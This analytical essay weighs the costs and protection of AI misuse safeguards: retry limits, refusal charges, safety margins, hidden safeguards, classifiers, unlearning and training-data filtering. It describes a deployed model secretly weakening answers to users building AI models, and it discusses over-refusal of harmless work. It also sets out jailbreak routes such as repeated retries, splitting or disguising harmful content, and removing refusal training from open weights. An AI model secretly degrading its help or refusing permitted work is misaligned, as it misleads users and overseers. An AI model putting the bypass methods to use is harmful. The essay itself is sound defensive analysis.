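A provider can make its blocks easy to lift and still limit how often people try again. For example, it could review any account that collects ten flags in a month. An attacker whose every failure triggers a flag would get about ten attempts per account and need 50 accounts to make 500 attempts. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest user's requests, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month would average one flag every two months and almost never reach ten in a month.

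A toxicologist, though, might have 5% of requests flagged and would reach the limit after about 200 requests. Someone whose conversation contains one suspicious document might also reach it, since the document can trigger a flag with every message. A fairer system would count repeated flags on the same document as one incident and compare the toxicologist with other toxicologists.

Counting flags also requires the provider to link a person's requests over time, which reduces privacy somewhat. Anthropic has tried to limit this loss of privacy for business customers. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, automated monitoring runs in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic doesn't keep the data, but some of it will be analyzed if there is "substantial evidence" of misuse.

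A provider can also impose a temporary limit. OpenAI uses seven-day restrictions for its cyber models. If every ten flags led to a restriction of that length, 500 attempts on one account would take nearly a year, which would give the provider time to notice the attack and retrain its classifier. An honest user who reached the limit by mistake would be restricted for a week. But an attacker with 50 accounts could make all 500 attempts in a day.

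Making a ban permanent adds little deterrence when accounts are cheap and easy to replace, and it mostly harms people the provider banned by mistake. A banned attacker loses only the price of a new account, while an honest customer may lose years of work. Permanent bans deter more when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the provider checks identity documents.

### Charging for refusals

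Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks". A request is usually free if a classifier blocks it before the model has written anything, but Anthropic charges for these refusals in three areas: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It chose these areas because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Refusals in cybersecurity remain free.

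Charging for each refusal does little to deter attackers unless the classifier is already hard to beat. Suppose each refusal costs five cents. An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would need 200 attempts on average and pay about $10, which would deter few attackers. If only one attempt in 300,000 succeeded, the average cost would be about $15,000.

A refusal can cost an honest user more than an attacker, because the price depends on the length of the request. Suppose a biologist's agent sends 200,000 tokens of accumulated notes with each request. Before any discount for already processed text, a mistaken refusal would cost the biologist about 500 times as much as an attacker would pay for a refused 400-token question. If a weaker model then answers, the biologist pays for that answer too, although Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again.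 Anthropic tells developers that even free refusals count against a customer's rate limits. A burst of mistaken refusals can therefore delay the customer's other work.

The low false positive rate in biology may also understate the burden on researchers. Fable 5 deliberately blocks much dual-use research, such as drug design. If Anthropic counts those blocks as correct, the rate leaves out refusals that hinder drug researchers.

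Exempting cybersecurity from the charge protects the programmers whose harmless requests the classifiers often flag. It also lets attackers retry for free in the field where they can test the results most quickly. Anthropic could reasonably extend the charge to cybersecurity once its classifiers make fewer mistakes there, but before then the charge would fall mostly on honest customers.

### The safety margin

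Limits on retries don't stop an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin makes such a success less useful to the attacker.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how dangerous a request is, and everything above 80 is harmful. A classifier with no margin blocks requests that appear to score above 80. If an attacker can disguise a request so that it looks 15 points safer, the model will answer requests with a true score of up to 95. If the classifier instead blocks everything that appears to score above 60, the same disguise only works for requests up to 75, which is below the harmful range. To get a harmful request answered, the attacker would need a disguise worth more than 20 points, the width of the margin. But honest users lose access to everything between 60 and 80.

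Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak according to how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within the margin, or sometimes something ambiguous.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The margin answers the second step of the objection. Some requests will always fall just outside the blocked area, but if the margin is wide enough, they are harmless. The margin also deliberately departs from minimal scope. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, though it expected this to frustrate users.

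A wide margin also makes flags less informative, because more of them come from honest users. If nine flags in ten come from people debugging their own code, counting flags becomes a poor way to find attackers. A provider that uses both a margin and flag counts could therefore give more weight to flags for clearly harmful requests than to flags within the margin.

### A bypass and its repair

The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 shows how a margin works. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

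Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models and produced only routine defensive work within or near the margin. In its tests, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, since its two newest models were off the market at the time. But comparing what the bypass enables with what other models can do is the right test, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on the competitors' models Anthropic names.

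The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but repeated attempts could defeat it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic is right that whatever still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

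The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. By Anthropic's own account, then, the change inconvenienced honest programmers without taking anything valuable away from attackers. The best defence of the decision is that a technique that reaches into the margin today might reach further with more work. Anthropic may also have had little choice, since it developed the classifier with the government while the export controls still applied. It has since cut its blocks in cybersecurity, which suggests that it can narrow at least some safeguards after widening them in this way.

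### Rating a bypass

Part of the problem was that developers and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

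| Score | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
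| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would probably have scored zero or close to it, although it led to two models being taken off the market.

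The scale covers only cybersecurity. In biology, a bypass could be much more serious, because Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

Measuring capability gain is a sensible way to test the second step of the objection, since a gap next to a narrow block matters only if it gives attackers something new. It is less convincing to give a technique a low score for ease of weaponisation because it takes skilled prompting and many retries, since software can make 500 attempts with little human effort. A technique that fails 99% of the time may therefore be almost as useful to an organised attacker as one that works at once.

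The draft also leaves out how much harmless work a repair may block for honest users. Developers could use the same levels to limit this. A CJS-0 finding would then justify almost no extra blocking, while a CJS-4 finding could justify a lot until a more precise repair was ready.

### The hidden safeguard

Retrying is much harder for an attacker who can't tell whether an attempt has failed. Anthropic took advantage of this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. If a user asked for help developing leading AI models, such as with training infrastructure, the software secretly made the answer less useful instead of refusing or switching to another model. Its methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal states.

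The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to roughly three in ten of their requests. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

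Anthropic hid the safeguard so it could keep it narrow. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the rest of the reasoning, which is that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The argument holds for attackers, who know to change something and try again after a refusal but may lose days to a poor answer before they suspect anything.

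A hidden restriction can waste days of an honest user's time too. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training small AI models for a travel app, work that only AI laboratories used to do. After a bad answer, such a developer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had applied. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned".

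The critics' best argument is that people can't contest a restriction they can't see. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that wrongful refusals have the advantage of soon drawing complaints. When the safeguard is hidden, the mistakes continue without the complaints, so Anthropic could support its claim of very few false positives only with its own checks. By contrast, when Fable 5's visible safeguards blocked the question "What is protein?", Understanding AI's reporter could publish the mistake.

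Anthropic backed down a day after the launch. It now visibly sends flagged requests of this kind to a weaker model, and it gives software that connects to Fable a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction.

By September, the development of competing models was one of the three areas where false positive rates were low enough for Anthropic to charge for refusals. Making the safeguard visible therefore doesn't seem to have forced the company to block broadly for long. But the low rates don't show how many people evade the visible version, so Anthropic may have been right that it is easier to evade.

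A provider can also tell users that a safeguard acted, but not exactly what triggered it. An attacker then learns that the attempt failed but not which words to change, while an honest user knows to seek help elsewhere or complain. This helps the honest user less than a full explanation would, but far more than a secretly weakened answer.

### Reading more and blocking less

A safeguard will miss more attacks if a developer narrows it only by raising the score at which it blocks. A developer can also narrow it by giving it more context, so that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of whether this works.

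Developers train these classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, allows explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with acquiring restricted ones.

Perez and Sharma presented the approach in January 2025. In the bounty programme, 183 active participants attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but some extracted harmful information, even though the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

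The researchers then described harmless content in much more detail, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. This improved version cut the success rate of generated attacks on chemical weapons questions from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but required 23.7% more computation. Most of the prototype's blocking was therefore unnecessary for good protection against these attacks, although generated attacks are a weaker test than attacks by determined people.

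Attackers got past the improved version's separate checks by splitting up or disguising harmful content so that neither side of the conversation looked dangerous by itself. In January 2026, Perez and Sharma reported on a successor that judges the answer together with the request. They built it in stages and had people attack each one:

| System | Computing cost, with separate checks as 100 | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
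|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged with the request | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A bypass counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. When the classifier read the request and answer together, the rates of serious bypasses and refusals both fell by about half. As the reply to the objection predicts, the safeguard inspected more, blocked less and was harder to bypass. Reading them together took 50% more computation than checking them separately.

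The final system removes nearly all of that overhead. A probe checks every exchange using numbers the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores. In a test on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

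The 3.5 in the table means that the final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the separate checks, not that the classifiers add 3.5% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that addition at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Relative to the separate checks in the table, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two stages before it, so some of its extra strength may have come from blocking more.

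The rates of serious bypasses are weaker evidence than they appear because they rest on few cases. Testers found only one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have expected about four at the rate for separate checks, so luck could explain part of the difference. The evidence is stronger when all three systems that judge the answer with the request are combined. Together they had eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for separate checks, which had 13 in 695,000. The systems guarded different models, but the researchers doubt that this affected the results much.

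The objection is therefore wrong to assume that narrowing a safeguard always makes attacks easier. Narrowing does make them easier if the developer only raises the threshold, but not necessarily if the safeguard also becomes more accurate. These results come from safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where most ordinary conversations look nothing like an attack. They may not carry over to cybersecurity, where it may be impossible to tell, even from the whole conversation, whether a defender or a criminal is asking.

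Providers need to limit retries even when they have better classifiers. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that first ran a classifier requiring little compute, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Counting flags or limiting repeated attempts could have made those tools much less useful without blocking more requests from ordinary users.

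## When a broad or permanent safeguard is better

Anthropic made its classifiers both narrower and harder to beat by having them read each answer together with the request. A developer without such an improvement usually has to give up some protection to make a safeguard narrower or easier to undo. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards sometimes act on harmless work.
2. A mistake does less damage if somebody can undo it.
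3. A mistake does less damage if it affects less.
4. The lost protection is worth less than the damage avoided.

Safeguards make mistakes, and those mistakes nearly always do less damage when they are narrow and reversible, although lifting a suspension doesn't help a researcher who has already missed a deadline. The argument for narrow, reversible safeguards therefore depends mainly on whether the damage they avoid outweighs the protection they give up. No general principle can establish that, because both amounts differ from case to case.

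A broad or permanent safeguard is better when the harm is so great that even a small loss of protection outweighs thousands of mistakes. A permanent safeguard is also better when attackers can undo a reversible one as easily as honest users can, because the reversible one then protects hardly anyone. A narrow, reversible safeguard is plainly better for something like a filter that keeps insults out of a poetry app.

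### A rule for widening a safeguard

A developer should widen a safeguard when

(fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm) > (added false positives × cost of each).

Suppose widening a classifier would lower the chance of a $100 million harm by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $100,000. Suppose it would also wrongly block 100,000 more requests.

| Cost of each wrong block | Total cost | Value of the harm prevented | Worth widening? |
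|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |
| $0.50, because the company quickly restores service | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, so faster recovery alone makes the broader safeguard worthwhile. The safeguard breaks even at $1 per mistake. If the company couldn't speed up recovery, it could still break even by adding only 20,000 wrong blocks at $5 each. Recoverability and minimal scope can therefore partly replace each other. In a real example, Anthropic's launch of Fable 5, fallback to a weaker model made it easier to justify blocking almost all of biology.

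The rule is easy to misuse because an average can hide a few very costly mistakes. If 99,900 of the wrong blocks cost 50 cents each but the other 100 each make somebody miss a deadline worth $1,000, the total is about $150,000 and widening is no longer worthwhile. A company could give urgent cases a faster appeal.

Easier recovery can also weaken the protection, because attackers may be able to use the recovery process too. If each mistake costs 50 cents, widening the safeguard stops being worthwhile once easier recovery removes more than half of the $100,000 benefit.

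The chance of harm is usually the least certain number. Suppose the company thinks widening is equally likely to lower it by 1 in 100 or by 1 in 10,000. The benefit is then either $1 million or $10,000. The average is $505,000, which would justify widening even at $5 per mistake. Uncertainty about a very large harm can therefore be a good reason for caution. But the same reasoning lets anyone justify almost any safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster, so a developer who relies on such an estimate should publish the evidence for it.

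### The value of waiting

The rule treats the decision as final, but a developer can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for natural environments. If people build on wild land, they can't restore it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build later, when they may know more about what it is worth. Leaving it alone therefore has an additional value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect", also in 1974.

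Suppose a developer can publish a model for anyone to download, either now or in a year. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe, in which case publication brings benefits of $10 million a year for the next two years. If it is dangerous, publication causes a net loss of $60 million whenever it happens. Publishing now has an expected value of

0.8 × $20 million − 0.2 × $60 million = $4 million.

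That is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, the developer could wait and publish only if it is, for an expected value of 0.8 × $10 million = $8 million. Waiting is better even though it gives up a year of benefits.

Economists use two measures here, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning for somebody who waits. In this example it is the full $8 million, because without the tests the developer would have no good reason to publish in the second year either. The other measure, from the theory of business investment, is the net gain from being able to wait, which is $4 million.

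If nobody tests the model during the year, waiting achieves nothing and the developer should publish now. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows why learning something during a pause matters. A temporary withdrawal was easier to justify than a permanent one because Anthropic could restore the model later, but nobody could have undone a serious attack. However, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reproduces Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Without those details, it was harder to find out quickly whether the withdrawal was necessary.

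The same argument can count against a safeguard. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as when a country invests in fishing boats that have no other use. Similarly, a developer who leaves virology out of a model's training data can't easily put it back. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, a classifier that blocks virology questions preserves more options, because the developer can relax it later.

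When the harm and the safeguard are both irreversible, option value doesn't automatically favour either side. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its new model could help someone design a pathogen, and considers destroying every copy. Destroying them might prevent an epidemic but might also deprive the world of a vaccine. The laboratory has to compare the likelihood and size of the two losses, or look for an option that commits it to neither. It could keep one encrypted copy offline, for example, if the remaining risk of theft is small enough.

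### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is irreversible. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it. Classifiers, fallbacks and account bans normally run on the provider's servers, so they offer no protection when somebody runs the model on their own computer.

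Refusal training stays with a model when its weights are released, but attackers can easily remove it because the underlying abilities remain in the weights. The developer of an open model therefore needs a safeguard that users can't undo, even though some of them will have good reasons to want to. No safeguard in the weights can make recovering those abilities impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model, so the developer can only make recovery as difficult as possible.

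One approach is unlearning, which removes an ability from a finished model. It would be the most convenient method, because a developer could wait for tests to reveal a dangerous ability and then delete only that. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested whether existing methods could do this without damaging related skills, and whether the ability would stay removed under attack. The tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as geography and Perl programming. No method met all the paper's requirements.

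Their results show a direct conflict between narrowness and permanence:

- Editing one of a model's 36 layers removed more than half of its Perl performance in all five runs, without exceeding the limits they had set for other damage. But every one of these models recovered at least half of the loss after training on just eight examples.
- Editing all 36 layers often damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before it had removed enough Perl. This happened in three of five runs, and in all five runs of a second attempt that tried to protect Bash.

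The broad edits were also hard to control. In one closely measured run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps.

Some models had kept their knowledge and learned only to refuse questions about it. Two of them refused all 159 geography questions, but chose the right answer about 91% of the time when the questions were multiple choice, compared with 96% for the unmodified model. These experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and larger models or better methods might give different results. Still, a developer who publishes a model today can't rely on unlearning alone.

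### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also prevent a model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strict version removed all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

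The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Circuit breakers quickly lost their effect even when the researchers trained the models on harmless text, as an honest user might. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same training.

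How much protection this provides depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material could be harder. The research dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

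Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents.

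*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little, much as Anthropic did with its safety margin. They found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. But their test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material, so it couldn't measure how much people who work in those fields would lose.

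A narrower filter can reduce that loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. It was also more effective on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine. Minimal scope is therefore still useful when a safeguard is permanent, because a developer can choose precisely what to leave out before the choice becomes irreversible.

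### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried more limited filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in two later stages of training. Moonshot removed that material from the open version but kept general programming tasks.

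Moonshot compared versions with and without the removal on its own test, which measures whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved about 90% as many tasks as the unfiltered version. The filtering reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

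One likely reason is that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, but a model can learn to reason about faulty code from almost any large collection of programs. The result is therefore weak evidence against filtering in biology, but it is a reason not to expect the same protection in cybersecurity.

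Moonshot says it didn't want an open model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It adds that open models also help defenders, for example when they look for flaws in old code that few people have checked. It is reasonable to compare the model with what attackers can already use, and an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek's model. But closed models come with classifiers and account checks that their providers can tighten, so an open model with the same ability is riskier.

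TechInformed reports that government agencies found the previous model, Kimi K3, could already attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directed it and gave it initial access. Moonshot's filtering probably prevented little harm. It probably also hindered honest security workers very little, since the released model can still do most of what they need.

### Knowledge in a removable part

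Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, which is why Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument". The model has the same gaps whether the user is a hospital researcher or an anonymous stranger. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this, but it would be too expensive for leading models.

Shilov and colleagues tried to get two versions from one training run by reserving a small part of the model for the sensitive subject:

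1. When the model trains on text labelled as sensitive, only the reserved part changes.
2. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
3. When a text has no clear label, the whole model can change.
4. After training, the developer can erase the reserved part or keep it.

They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the sensitive subject. They then measured how much further training it took to restore the model's knowledge of biology:

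| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental topics | 92 million tokens |
| Erasing the reserved part | 92 million tokens |

Erasing the reserved part was as durable as applying the broadest filter, and it left the model with some of the medical and chemical knowledge that the filter removed. Reaching the same general ability took about 5% more computation.

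The method also works well despite labelling mistakes, because unlabelled sensitive text tends to change mostly the reserved part. In another test, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only about as much Spanish as it normally would from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text.

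*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several modules, which a provider can switch on or off based on a user's needs and how much the provider trusts them. AE Studio (2026), the company where most of the team works, reports that one such model can approximate several separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The company describes the research as preliminary, and the leading models are far larger.

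If the method works at that scale, a safeguard could be permanent for the public but reversible for the developer. The developer would erase the sensitive modules from the version it publishes and keep the complete model on its own servers for verified users. Switching the modules off in the published version would not be enough, because anyone who downloaded it could switch them back on.

### No appeal against missing knowledge

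If a classifier wrongly blocks a request, the user can complain and the provider can lift the block, but there is no block to lift if the model never learned the subject. The user may not realise that a safeguard is responsible, because a model with a gap in its knowledge may give a confident wrong answer. The safeguard Anthropic apologised for was hidden in much the same way, but the company could make it visible within days.

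The decision rule can include this cost. Suppose a filter leaves 2,000 honest virologists with a worse model for two years, costing each of them $500 a year, or $2 million in total. To justify that cost, the filter would have to lower the chance of a $100 million harm by 2 in 100, which is a lot to expect from one safeguard. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, it would have to lower the chance by only 2 in a million. Permanent filtering is therefore much easier to justify for knowledge that could contribute to a pandemic and that few people need from an open model than for knowledge that programmers use every day.

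Honest users also have some ways to compensate. A virologist can give a filtered model the relevant papers, since it can use information that somebody supplies. Attackers can do this too, but they would first have to find the dangerous information, while the virologist probably has the papers already. Further training is another option, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that it may work less well than including the material from the start.

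A provider can also offer a complete model to people it has verified. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) favours this approach because blanket restrictions prevent beneficial uses. But verified access doesn't help everyone with a legitimate need. A hospital laboratory may use an open model because its patient data can't leave the building, so it can't send its questions to a provider's servers. Unless the provider will install the complete model at the hospital, the laboratory has to rely on the filtered model and whatever papers its staff can supply.
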